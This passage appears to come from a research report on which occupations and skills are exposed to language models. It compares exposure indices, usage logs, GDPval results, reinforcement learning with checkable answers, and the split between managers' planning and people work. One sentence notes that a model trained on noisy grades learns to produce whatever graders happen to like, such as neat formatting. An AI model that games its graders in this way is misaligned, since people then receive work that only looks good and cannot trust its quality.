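Much of the disagreement comes from a few categories that make up a large share of each company's usage. Editing written material accounts for 15% of ChatGPT use, designing computer systems or applications for 17% of Claude use, and gathering information from physical or electronic sources for 23% of Copilot use, whereas no activity in the survey accounts for more than about 4%.

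Bick and colleagues attribute this to how O*NET describes work. Its activities usually combine an action with the purpose it serves in a job. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse some data, the matching O*NET activity is researching topics in an area of expertise. The program that sorts the conversations has the text of the request but usually no information about who sent it, so it may assign a general label such as analysing data to identify trends, which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Similarly, only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing written material, although far more people edit. Jobs for which O*NET does list a general activity can therefore be credited with usage from other jobs.

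The companies also count differently. OpenAI counts each message separately, while Anthropic and Microsoft classify whole conversations. Each chatbot also attracts different users. Still, the companies' data are more similar in the order of activities than in their size. The rank correlations between the three companies, which compare only order, are between 0.62 and 0.69.

People's requests also differ from what the model does in response. *Working with AI* (2025) analyzes the two separately in 200,000 Copilot conversations. Users most often wanted help gathering information and writing, while the model most often provided information and assistance, wrote, taught and advised. A request for information can therefore turn into something close to instruction.

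### Skills and logged use

Jadhav and Danve correlated each skill with Anthropic's score for how much of an occupation's work shows up in Claude use. Programming has the strongest positive correlation (+0.455), followed by reading comprehension (+0.372), writing (+0.369) and active listening (+0.338). Persuasion and negotiation also correlate positively. Operation and control (−0.456), operations monitoring (−0.404) and troubleshooting (−0.397) correlate negatively.

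This is only partly independent support for the exposure scores. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) explains that a task gets a positive score on Anthropic's usage measure only if it appears at least 100 times in the records and Eloundou and colleagues' GPT-4 ratings from 2023 had already marked it as exposed. If GPT-4 rated a counselling task E0, people could discuss it with Claude every day and it would still score zero. The median occupation has a score of zero, so the correlations also depend heavily on a minority of jobs with substantial use.

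Among the tasks that pass this filter, the 2023 ratings hardly predict which ones people use Claude for. Mouchel and colleagues scored the ratings' predictions at 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People used Claude about as much for tasks rated as needing extra software as for tasks rated as needing only a chatbot.

Jadhav and Danve also gave four models 263 written tasks covering all 35 skills, but they scored the answers on features such as length and structure without checking whether they were correct. Longer answers scored higher, so the models did better on hard tasks than on easy ones. The scores therefore don't reliably show which skills the models have.

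Three jobs with high exposure scores show how much the choice of evidence can matter. The task and time figures below come from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the adoption rates from Bick and colleagues, and the usage scores from Anthropic's data as reported by Jadhav and Danve.

| Occupation | Tasks highly exposed | Time highly exposed | Workers using AI | Claude usage score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
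| Computer programmers | 70% | 91% | 81% | 0.745 |
| Data entry keyers | 77% | 94% | 27% | 0.671 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 78% | 30% | 0.701 |

Programmers are near the top on every measure. Customer service representatives have the second-highest usage score of any occupation, yet fewer than a third of them say they use AI. One likely reason is that Anthropic's data include traffic from software that other companies build on Claude, so a retailer's automated help desk adds to the logged use for customer service even if no representative uses it. Anthropic's formula also gives more weight to use with little human involvement. A high usage score can therefore mean that workers use AI, that employers use it in their place, or that the classifier put other people's questions under customer service.

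### Changing the rater and the weights

Most exposure scores now come from a model rather than a person, and the choice of model can change them a great deal. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the Eloundou rubric to three leading models. Average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and the models agreed on as few as 57% of labels. In a comparison of more and less exposed workers over time, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model scored exposure. A county-level estimate also changed from clearly negative to positive but not statistically significant.

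According to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, written by one of the three researchers, the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Yin and colleagues recommend reporting results from several models. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, they also call the method circular because the technology being studied does the measuring.

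The order of jobs varies much less between raters than the scores do. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, the share of British jobs that score above 0.5 runs from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another, but the rank correlations between any two of the nine raters are between 0.74 and 0.92. Reading and writing long documents are near the top of the 44 activities, along with keeping up to date and applying new knowledge. Physical strength and stamina are the bottom two with every rater. Running the same model twice gives almost the same order, but switching to another version from the same company can change it as much as switching companies.

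Agreement among models does not prove that they are right, because they may have learned the same opinions about AI from the same texts. But the British index has some support from outside the models. When one randomly chosen worker uses AI and another doesn't, the index scores the AI user higher about 72% of the time.

Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give tasks that need extra software. Beta gives them half weight. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of American workers in occupations that score above 0.5. With GPT-4's 2023 labels, the number is 5.5 million at zero weight, 36.2 million at half weight and 74.1 million at full weight. With new labels from seven open models, it ranges from 13.9 million to 48.7 million. They argue that the right weight can't be determined from data, because it depends on how much to count savings that nobody can yet make.

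The weight given to software-dependent tasks can change the order too. Mouchel and colleagues compared the 2023 scores with their own index, adjusted to match Claude use. The rank correlation is 0.92 when these tasks get half weight but only 0.54 when they get none. Even at half weight, some scores change a lot. Court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The largest falls are in jobs with physical constraints or live interaction, and the largest rises are in jobs built around analysis and documents. Part of this comes from instructing the models to split each task into steps and label it by the step that takes the most time. The adjustment to Claude use also favours the kinds of work that Claude's customers do.

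### The parts of the ranking that hold up

The firmest result is that equipment and manual skills rank low. This holds for time spent, logged use and every rater, and the main exceptions are a few surprising adoption rates in the survey, such as the one for construction equipment operators. Reading, writing and data analysis stay near the top throughout. Researchers can be much surer of this ranking than of how many jobs count as highly exposed.

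Clerical and customer-service jobs keep their high scores less reliably. Weighting by time spent lowers the scores of jobs with a lot of customer contact, and many kinds of clerks use AI far less than predicted. These jobs depend heavily on reading and writing, so a high rating for those skills does not guarantee that workers use AI.

Jobs based on analysis tend to rank above jobs based on live contact with people, and the gap usually widens when researchers account for time, use surveys or give raters stricter instructions. The evidence on individual social skills is thinner. The positive link for negotiation and persuasion comes from usage scores that leave out any task the 2023 ratings had marked as unexposed. Neither the time estimates nor the survey includes a correlation for any of O*NET's six social skills.

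## Why analysis and problem-solving in text score high

Analytic jobs such as actuary and economist keep or raise their exposure scores when researchers count working time instead of tasks. Four features of analytic work could explain why language models suit it:

1. The inputs and outputs are text, numbers or code, so a model doesn't have to sense or move anything.
2. Much of the knowledge is in writing, so models learn it from their training data.
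3. A person or a program can check many of the answers, so developers can train models by trial and reward.
4. The work splits into pieces that a worker can hand over along with the context.

Each feature holds for some analytic tasks and fails for others, and the failures help to explain where models still struggle.

### How models do on real work products

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with experienced professionals on samples of real work. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the American economy. From these they chose the occupations with the largest total pay, counting only those where at least 60% of tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a finished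 product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's product with an expert's. The products carried no labels, although graders may have recognised some models by their style. Each comparison took more than an hour.

The best model in the first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

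OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for the next generation of models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* scores newer models on the same tasks, but its Elo ratings compare models only with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the next two models, from Meta and Moonshot, are within ten points of it. In an earlier version of the ranking, reported in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol is 254 points above GPT-5.5. Under the standard Elo formula, a gap that size means judges prefer the stronger model's work about four times in five. The best current models would therefore probably do better against experts than GPT-5.5 did.

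GDPval's tasks have most of the four features by design, so the scores show how well models do analytic work under favourable conditions.

### Text, numbers and code

Financial analysts, unlike plumbers, work with information that is already on a screen. In the simulation by Wan and colleagues, the need for physical interaction is the most common reason that a chatbot saves little time. Patwardhan and colleagues found that occupations whose tasks are more digital tend to involve more non-routine cognitive work and less manual work.

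Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that computers often do well at things people find hard, such as chess and algebra, and badly at things people find easy, such as picking up a cup. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, offers an evolutionary explanation. Evolution has had a very long time to refine seeing and moving, so nearly everyone does them well and machines have little room to improve on human performance. Mathematics and programming are recent, and people differ widely in how good they are at them.

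Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors: how much human performance varies, how much training data exists, how much unwritten knowledge the task needs, and whether the brain has a built-in advantage. Management, technical and science jobs scored as the most exposed, and maintenance, agriculture and construction jobs as the least. The scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues, although Schaal didn't ask the models to estimate time savings.

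This is weak evidence about what models can do, because models supplied all the ratings. The instructions also used debugging software as an example of a task with abundant data, which may have raised the scores for programming jobs.

The word "text" in the explanation is now too narrow, because what matters is whether the material is digital. About two-thirds of GDPval tasks come with at least one reference file, and the files include drawings, photographs, audio and video. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer.

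Digital material alone isn't enough for a high score. Wan and colleagues found that live interaction and real-time monitoring also limit the savings from AI on many tasks. An emergency dispatcher works with speech and a map on a screen, but can't control when calls come in and has to stay on the line.

### Knowledge that is in writing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. To predict well, the model has to learn the facts and methods in that text. Analysis is well covered, because textbooks, court opinions, published research and public code contain both the rules and many worked examples. Hundreds of texts explain how to value a bond, for instance.

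Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but can't easily put into words. They learn it by doing the work or watching someone else do it. A mechanic may know from the sound of a pump that a bearing is failing, and an experienced auditor may feel that a set of accounts is too tidy before finding anything wrong. As the auditor's example shows, tacit knowledge is part of analytic work too.

Researchers know less about how much tacit knowledge analysts use. Schaal's paper describes tacit knowledge as rising with wages in one passage and falling with wages in another, so the ratings aren't enough to show whether well-paid analysts depend on it more than other workers do. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge, so their scores apply to the part of each job that an expert could write down.

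The knowledge needed to solve a problem can be in writing even when the answer is not. OpenAI reports that an internal version of GPT-5.5 helped find a proof about Ramsey numbers, which concern how big a network can grow before a certain pattern must appear in it. The mathematics behind the proof is in textbooks and papers, but the argument was new.

Lean, a program that checks proofs, later verified the result. Work that a program can check is also among the easiest to train a model on.

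### Answers that someone can check

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning, in which the model practises. In a simple version, it works like this:

1. Developers collect problems with answers that a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known result or a coding task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
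3. The program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong attempt a reward of 0.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts with a positive result more likely and attempts with a negative result less likely.
5. The process repeats over a large number of problems.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each attempt's reward gives +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. The model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two correct attempts. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, every attempt scores zero after the subtraction and the model learns nothing. The most useful problems are therefore those it solves only some of the time.

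A model can learn methods that no one has written down, as long as its results can be checked during training. Checkable answers can therefore make up for some missing written knowledge. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, improved by playing against itself, with the rules of the game determining who had won.

Much professional work, however, can't be checked against a known correct answer. A memo on whether to enter a new market may look sensible and prove wrong three years later, for reasons that have little to do with the memo. Developers can ask people or other models to grade such work, but the grades are noisy. Two GDPval experts who judged the same pair of products agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. A model that learns from such grades also learns to produce whatever graders happen to like,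 such as neat formatting.

Auer and colleagues cited a related warning from the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024. He argued that the early evidence of gains from AI came from tasks that are easy to learn and have clear outcomes, and that gains elsewhere could take much longer.

Scores that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra fit this argument fairly well. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out the logic of a program without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, though extra attempts help only when there is a way to check which one worked. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

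On GeneBench Pro, where models carry out long analyses of genetic and other biological data, scores are much lower and the gain from one model to the next is smaller. GPT-6 Astra scored 37.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 32.3%. According to OpenAI, the data in the original GeneBench can be ambiguous or wrong and the model gets little guidance, so it has to judge which figures to trust. The two tests also differ in subject and length, so the need for judgement may not explain the whole gap.

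### The time it takes to check

Checking matters again when a worker uses the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how long a GDPval task takes if an expert lets a model try it once, reviews the product, and does the whole task personally if the product isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × expert's time

An expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do one of the 220 graded tasks and 109 minutes to review an attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times as fast as the expert, but succeeded only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews GPT-5's attempt and does the task when it fails, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves only 11%, well under the 25% that Wan and colleagues require for moderate exposure.

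If a tie counts as good enough, GPT-5.5's rate is 84.9%. With the other figures unchanged, the expected time falls to about 175 minutes, a saving of 57%, which is enough for high exposure. Review now limits the gain, because even a model that never failed would leave the 109 minutes of review, and the saving couldn't go above about 72%.

The formula assumes that the expert notices every failure, and it leaves out the harm serious mistakes can do. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or worse. About 3% were "catastrophic", a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

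### Pieces that a worker can hand over

A GDPval task is already defined, with the instructions and files in one place. Analysts spend much of their effort getting to that point, by noticing the problem, deciding what the client wants to know and working out which version of a spreadsheet to use.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this preparation matters by shortening the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length. They removed hints about where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what the finished product should look like. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. An employee would already know some of that context from the job. OpenAI describes its later models as better at handling ambiguity, but the published GDPval scores don't measure this because those tasks come with full instructions.

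In the 2025 results, models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

OpenAI's scores for GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, show the same divide between self-contained problems and longer work.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level maths problems | 97.6% |
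| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96.0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional workflows | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out multi-step work in business software | 41.4% |
| Internal data science tasks | Do data science tasks that OpenAI collected | 40.9% |

The tests have different pass marks, so 41% on one doesn't mean the same as 41% on another. Even so, a model that solves nearly all the research-level maths problems has the reasoning for ordinary data science. It more likely struggles to find the right inputs, keep track of many steps and produce what the client asked for. OpenAI's July figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are similar, at 43.2% on the company's own set of management consulting tasks and 53% on a test of finance work.

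These scores are rising quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on AutomationBench, and GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that within a few months.

### Private data and company systems

Some analytic tasks are hard to hand over because the worker can't give the model the data. Wan and colleagues sorted the reasons their simulated workers gave for small time savings. Apart from limits inherent in a chatbot, such as having no body, the main reasons were privacy and proprietary systems, meaning software and databases that only the employer can use. For example, a hospital analyst may need patient records to forecast staffing, but the hospital may forbid pasting them into a chatbot. GDPval leaves out tasks that require personal data or proprietary software, so its scores are weak evidence about such work.

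Wan and colleagues give an example of how much access to a system can change an estimate. A restaurant host records reservations and keeps a waiting list. The updated rubric rates AI's time saving on this task at 80% to 100%. The simulated host estimates 25% or less, because a chatbot that can't see the list or message the guests is little help. The saving could be large if the restaurant connected the model to its booking system.

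Wan and colleagues assumed a chatbot that works separately from the company's software, which is already out of date in many offices. OpenAI markets GPT-5.6 partly on its ability to use documents and messages from Slack, Microsoft 365 and Google Drive. Companies can also find ways around privacy rules. OpenAI says its finance team used its Codex software to review 24,771 tax forms, in a process that excluded personal information, and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. This is a company's account of its own product, but it shows that the barrier depends partly on how an employer sets up the work. Rules on medical, legal and financial records are harder to get around.

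Access is also only part of the explanation. Among the tasks where Wan and colleagues expect a chatbot to save at least a quarter of the time, 79% show little or no use in Claude's records. One example is administering construction contracts, an architect's task in which a model could summarise clauses and compare payment schedules with inspection reports.

### Critical thinking and science since 2023

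The 2023 conclusion that science and critical thinking make a job less exposed is out of date, because the raters scored a system built before developers began training models at scale on long chains of reasoning with checkable answers.

Auer and colleagues made a similar assumption in 2024, that AI would master skills in order from the easiest for people to the hardest. The advanced skills at the core of well-paid jobs would then be among the last it mastered. For the best-paid quarter of workers, a highly capable AI in their simulation exposes 62% of side skills, such as a doctor's bookkeeping, but only 20% of core skills.

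How hard a skill is for people is a poor guide to how long it will stay out of reach for AI models. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all the research-level maths problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, yet it fails at many office workflows that a junior employee could finish. This is close to what Moravec's paradox would predict.

Part of the 2023 view still holds, for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Scientists collect samples, run instruments and visit sites, which helps explain why science still has one of the weakest links to exposure in the 2026 correlations. Critical thinking also includes deciding which question is worth asking and whether to trust a set of figures. GPT-5's trouble with the shorter prompts and the low scores on GeneBench Pro suggest that models are weaker at these judgements. O*NET gives each job a single critical thinking rating that covers both choosing a problem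 and solving one set by someone else, so the exposure scores can't show how much of an analyst's critical thinking is the kind that models do well.

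## Management: planning and paperwork versus leading people

O*NET's ratings for management skills cover work done mostly with text and numbers, such as budgeting, scheduling, forecasting and reporting, as well as work done mostly with people, such as hiring, motivating staff, settling disputes and answering for results. A finding that exposed jobs need management skills therefore does not show which part of a manager's work AI could speed up.

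The four resource-management skills divide only roughly into planning and paperwork versus leading people. Managing financial resources means deciding how to spend money and accounting for it. Managing personnel is mostly leading people, but it also includes identifying the best person for a job, which a manager can do partly from written records. Time management covers other people's time as well as the manager's own.

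Job adverts also mix the two kinds of work. According to the OECD's web page *The Future of Work*, 72% of vacancies in highly exposed occupations list at least one management skill. But the OECD's management and business process skills include project management, budgeting, accounting, administration and clerical tasks. Many of those jobs may involve keeping a project on budget but not leading anyone.

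### One manager's tasks, sorted and scored

O*NET OnLine lists 26 tasks for human resources managers in order of importance. The table below sorts them into planning and paperwork ("planning") and leading or dealing with people ("people"), and labels them using the 2023 rubric of Eloundou and colleagues. The sorting and labels are an illustration, not published ratings, and another rater would change some of them.

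| Rank | Task (shortened) | Kind | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act as a link between management and employees | People | E0 |
| 2 | Direct and supervise staff | People | E0 |
| 3 | Handle understaffing, disputes, firing and discipline | People | E0 |
| 4 | Represent the organisation at hearings | People | E0 |
| 5 | Negotiate bargaining agreements | People | E2 |
| 6 | Advise managers on policy, such as equal opportunity | Planning | E2 |
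| 7 | Plan and run orientation for new employees | People | E0 |
| 8 | Analyse and change pay and benefits policies | Planning | E2 |
| 9 | Recruit, interview and select applicants | People | E0 |
| 10 | Investigate and report on industrial accidents | Planning | E0 |
| 11 | Analyse data to find the causes of personnel problems | Planning | E2 |
| 12 | Administer pay, benefits and performance systems | Planning | E2 |
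| 13 | Prepare and follow budgets | Planning | E2 |
| 14 | Keep records and compile statistical reports | Planning | E2 |
| 15 | Give employees and applicants information on policies and pay | Planning | E1 |
| 16 | Direct training and labour relations activities | People | E0 |
| 17 | Conduct exit interviews | People | E0 |
| 18 | Oversee the classification and rating of jobs | Planning | E1 |
| 19 | Analyse training needs and design programmes | Planning | E1 |
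| 20 | Allocate staff, making appropriate matches | Planning | E2 |
| 21 | Forecast staffing needs | Planning | E2 |
| 22 | Study legislation, arbitration decisions and contracts | Planning | E2 |
| 23 | Develop or run special projects, such as on pay equity | Planning | E2 |
| 24 | Develop, give and evaluate applicant tests | Planning | E1 |
| 25 | Contract with vendors for employee services | People | E2 |
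| 26 | Help dismissed employees find work or relocate | People | E0 |

Most of the people tasks get an E0 under the rubric's rule about human contact, but the two negotiating tasks get an E2, like the rubric's negotiating example. Most planning tasks get an E2 because the figures are in company systems that a chatbot alone can't reach. Eloundou and colleagues also gave an E2 to a restaurant host's task of drawing up staff rotas, according to Singulariki's *Prepare staff work schedules*, a page on a site that compiles public job data. The accident task counts as planning because it ends in a report, but it gets an E0 because someone has to visit the site and question witnesses.

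| Tasks | Number | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and paperwork | 15 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Leading and dealing with people | 11 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Whole job | 26 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The job's beta of 0.38 describes neither group well. The gap between the groups doesn't depend on a few doubtful labels. If a rater changed four of the nine people tasks from E0 to E2, for instance because software could screen job applications, that group's beta would rise only to 0.27.

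The people tasks also fill the first five places on O*NET's list. On these labels, the more important half of the list has a beta of 0.23, compared with 0.54 for the less important half. Averaging all tasks equally therefore makes the job look more exposed than its most important duties are.

The most important work doesn't necessarily take the most time, and O*NET's survey of human resources managers suggests that they do plenty of both kinds of work every day. All of them use e-mail daily, and 81% have face-to-face discussions daily. Another figure from the survey is that 41% face conflict at least once a week but not every day.

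### Why ability-based scores put executives near the top

The OECD measures exposure with Felten and colleagues' ability-based index and counts an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least one standard deviation above the average. Twenty-one occupation groups meet this threshold, including managing directors and chief executives, managers of business services and administration, and sales and marketing managers. Managers come first in the published list and street vendors last, but the order appears to follow occupation codes, not scores.

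The OECD's *AI and Employment* attributes the result to the abilities in which AI has improved most: putting information in order, memorising, comparing things quickly and reasoning from general rules to particular cases. Managers rely on these abilities, as do engineers and lawyers.

The index is a weighted average, so a job can score high partly because it involves little physical work. As an invented example, suppose AI's link to understanding written text is 0.9, to deductive reasoning 0.8 and to physical strength 0.1. A manager whose job gives these abilities weights of 4, 4 and 1 scores (3.6 + 3.2 + 0.1) / 9, or 0.77. A warehouse worker whose job gives them weights of 2, 2 and 5 scores 0.43.

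O*NET's list of abilities covers thinking, the senses, movement and strength. Negotiation, social perceptiveness and personnel management are on its separate list of skills, so the ability-based index leaves them out. O*NET OnLine lists oral expression first among the abilities of human resources managers. The index gives it the same weight whether the manager is presenting a budget or telling someone they have lost their job.

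A high score means that AI has advanced in the general abilities an executive uses. It doesn't estimate the hours a chatbot would save, and it can't separate planning from leading people. Scores based on tasks and on chatbot use can be much lower. Singulariki's *Administrative Services Managers* puts those managers at the 55th percentile of American occupations on the Eloundou zeta score and at the 25th on Microsoft's measure of how well Copilot use matches a job. The comparison is loose because the OECD's group of business services and administration managers is broader than this one occupation.

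The ability-based index is still the best predictor of adoption among the scores that Bick and colleagues tested. In their survey, adoption is high among managers but low for tasks that involve direct interaction with people. Managers can use AI heavily for planning and paperwork while leading people much as before.

### How models do on managers' documents

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists the 44 occupations covered by GDPval, a test that compares models' work with that of experienced professionals. Twelve of the occupations are managers or first-line supervisors, including financial managers, sales managers and supervisors of police and detectives.

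Results for managers were mixed in 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that models did particularly well on sales managers' tasks and struggled with those of financial managers. *When to choose AI over humans*, a personal blog post that charts OpenAI's data, shows AI beating administrative services managers 62% of the time. AI also beat most other kinds of managers, but accountants beat AI 76% of the time. Models therefore handle some kinds of planning and paperwork better than others. One possible reason is that a wrong total spoils a financial document, while a sales plan can be good in many ways.

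Results by industry point the same way. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models nearly matched experts in government, retail and wholesale trade. Managers and supervisors make up six of the 14 occupations tested in those three industries, compared with six of the 30 in the other industries. The industry averages also include jobs such as order clerks and pharmacists, so they are only indirect evidence about managers.

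The figures for single occupations are imprecise because each occupation has only five graded tasks, although graders made nine comparisons per task for each model. Doing well on one more task could raise a model's rate by as much as 20 percentage points. Newer models are much better overall, but OpenAI reports its GPT-5.5 result for all occupations combined.

A high win rate also doesn't show that a model can do a job to an employer's satisfaction. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks come from a single research group, so the result may not apply to managers' work elsewhere.

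The larger limit for management is that GDPval leaves out communication between people. The police supervisor's tasks all end in a document or other file, and none involves calming an angry officer or deciding whom to trust with a difficult case. OpenAI accepts that a written list of tasks leaves out part of most jobs. Good scores for managers therefore provide evidence about the planning half of the table above, but almost none about leading people.

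### Who reviews the work

Faster paperwork can add to a manager's supervisory work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated time savings by assuming that an expert reviews the model's work but nobody reviews a human's, though they note that a supervisor commonly would. If a manager spends the same 109 minutes reviewing either one, and an employee redoes the task whenever the model fails, the manager has to review each failed task twice.

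| | Employee alone | GPT-5 tries first | GPT-5.5 tries first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's time | 404 minutes | 246 minutes | 61 minutes |
| Manager's review time | 109 minutes | 175 minutes | 125 minutes |

With both models, total time falls and the employee saves time, but the manager spends more because they review every attempt by the model and then the employee's version of the failed ones. The calculation somewhat favors GPT-5.5 because it counts ties with the expert as good enough for that model but counts only outright wins for GPT-5. A manager could avoid the extra review by letting employees check the model's work, but would still be responsible for any mistakes they missed.

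### AI in the manager's place

Some researchers want AI to take over the coordinating role itself. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes a "manager agent" that would run a team of people and AI systems. It would have to:

- break a broad and often ambiguous goal into tasks, and work out which depend on which
- assign each task to a person or AI system according to skills, availability and resources
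- track progress and clear up whatever is holding the work back
- change the plan when something unexpected happens
- report plans, progress and problems to the human in charge

Nearly all of this is planning and paperwork. The list doesn't include hiring, disciplining or motivating people, and a human stakeholder still sets the goals and can intervene. Even so, models have been weak at the first item, as GPT-5's trouble with the shorter GDPval prompts showed. Assigning tasks to people also requires knowing those people, which is much harder than knowing another AI system's skills.

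In some workplaces, software already directs people without having a manager's title. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) studied workers in healthcare, finance and management who use AI systems every day, and sorted the systems into assistants, arbiters and managers. It counts a system as a manager if workers treat its output as the default instruction and organise their behaviour around it, whether because of formal oversight, workplace norms or colleagues' expectations.

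The finance cases in the same study show that software can take over one kind of management work and leave the other to people. Automated underwriting systems decided whether to approve a loan, a judgement that a bank manager might once have made. Bank staff, including branch managers, still told customers the decision and talked with those who were disappointed.

Experiments can also put an AI in charge of people. In the first experiment of *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants did a collaborative task and then learned that an AI manager would judge their performance and choose the best player for a bonus. Before and after its decision, they rated the manager's trustworthiness and other qualities, and their own willingness to work with it. The researchers actually picked the winner at random and told participants so only at the end.

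This design isolates how people react to an AI boss. The paper's title states its main finding, that a human-like appearance changes those reactions. The study can't show whether AI is good at judging people, since no AI judged anyone. But participants formed opinions about a manager whose decisions had nothing to do with their work, which suggests a problem for employers who rely on staff feedback to evaluate an AI manager.

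### Can planning be separated from knowing the people?

Experienced managers might object that the split between planning and leading people is artificial. O*NET's task of allocating staff with "appropriate matches between personnel" looks like planning, but a good match depends on who works well together and who is ready for a harder job. Similarly, a budget depends on knowing which department head always asks for too much, and a staffing forecast depends on sensing who is about to leave. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and some is too sensitive to write down. If planning depends on such knowledge, a model that lacks it would produce plans that look good but fail in practice.

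A task counts as exposed if a model lets the manager finish it in half the time at equal quality. The model doesn't need to know the staff, because the manager can supply that knowledge. For example, a restaurant manager might spend an hour on the weekly rota, with 20 minutes spent thinking about people, such as which two cooks have quarrelled, and 40 spent filling shifts and checking hours. If software cut the 40 minutes to five and the manager spent another five checking the draft, the task would take 30 minutes, which is just enough of a saving for an E2.

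If thinking about people takes 35 of the 60 minutes, however, the same software cuts the total only to 45 minutes. That 25% saving falls short of the Eloundou threshold and only just meets the one that Wan and colleagues use for moderate exposure. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how much of a planning task is thinking about the people involved. That share is probably small for compiling absence statistics and large for choosing a team leader's successor.

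The reply works less well for quality, because equal quality under the rubric depends on what the recipient would notice or care about. Staff may accept an unpopular rota from a manager who knows their circumstances but resent the same rota from software. Drawing up the rota may also be how a manager learns that two cooks have quarrelled, so a manager who hands over the task could gradually lose the knowledge that the software needs.

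## What language models can do in social tasks

Raters who follow the 2023 rubric's rule about human contact don't have to consider whether a model could handle the conversation. To find out, researchers have to give models social tasks and compare their results with people's.

Social tasks draw on four abilities: knowing the right response, putting it into words, sustaining a live exchange and coordinating within a group. A model can have some of these without the others. Suppose a hotel receptionist is dealing with a guest whose room isn't ready. She has to work out that he is more embarrassed than angry, because his parents are waiting in the lobby, and find words that acknowledge his embarrassment. She has to keep the conversation going while he turns down one offer after another without saying what he would accept. She also has to get housekeeping, the manager and the restaurant to act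 together.

### Knowing the right response

Psychologists test emotional intelligence by describing a situation and asking for the most likely feeling or the best action. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people. The gap was widest, at 30 percentage points, on the two tests set in the workplace. The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, with 112 to 200 people each, many of them students.

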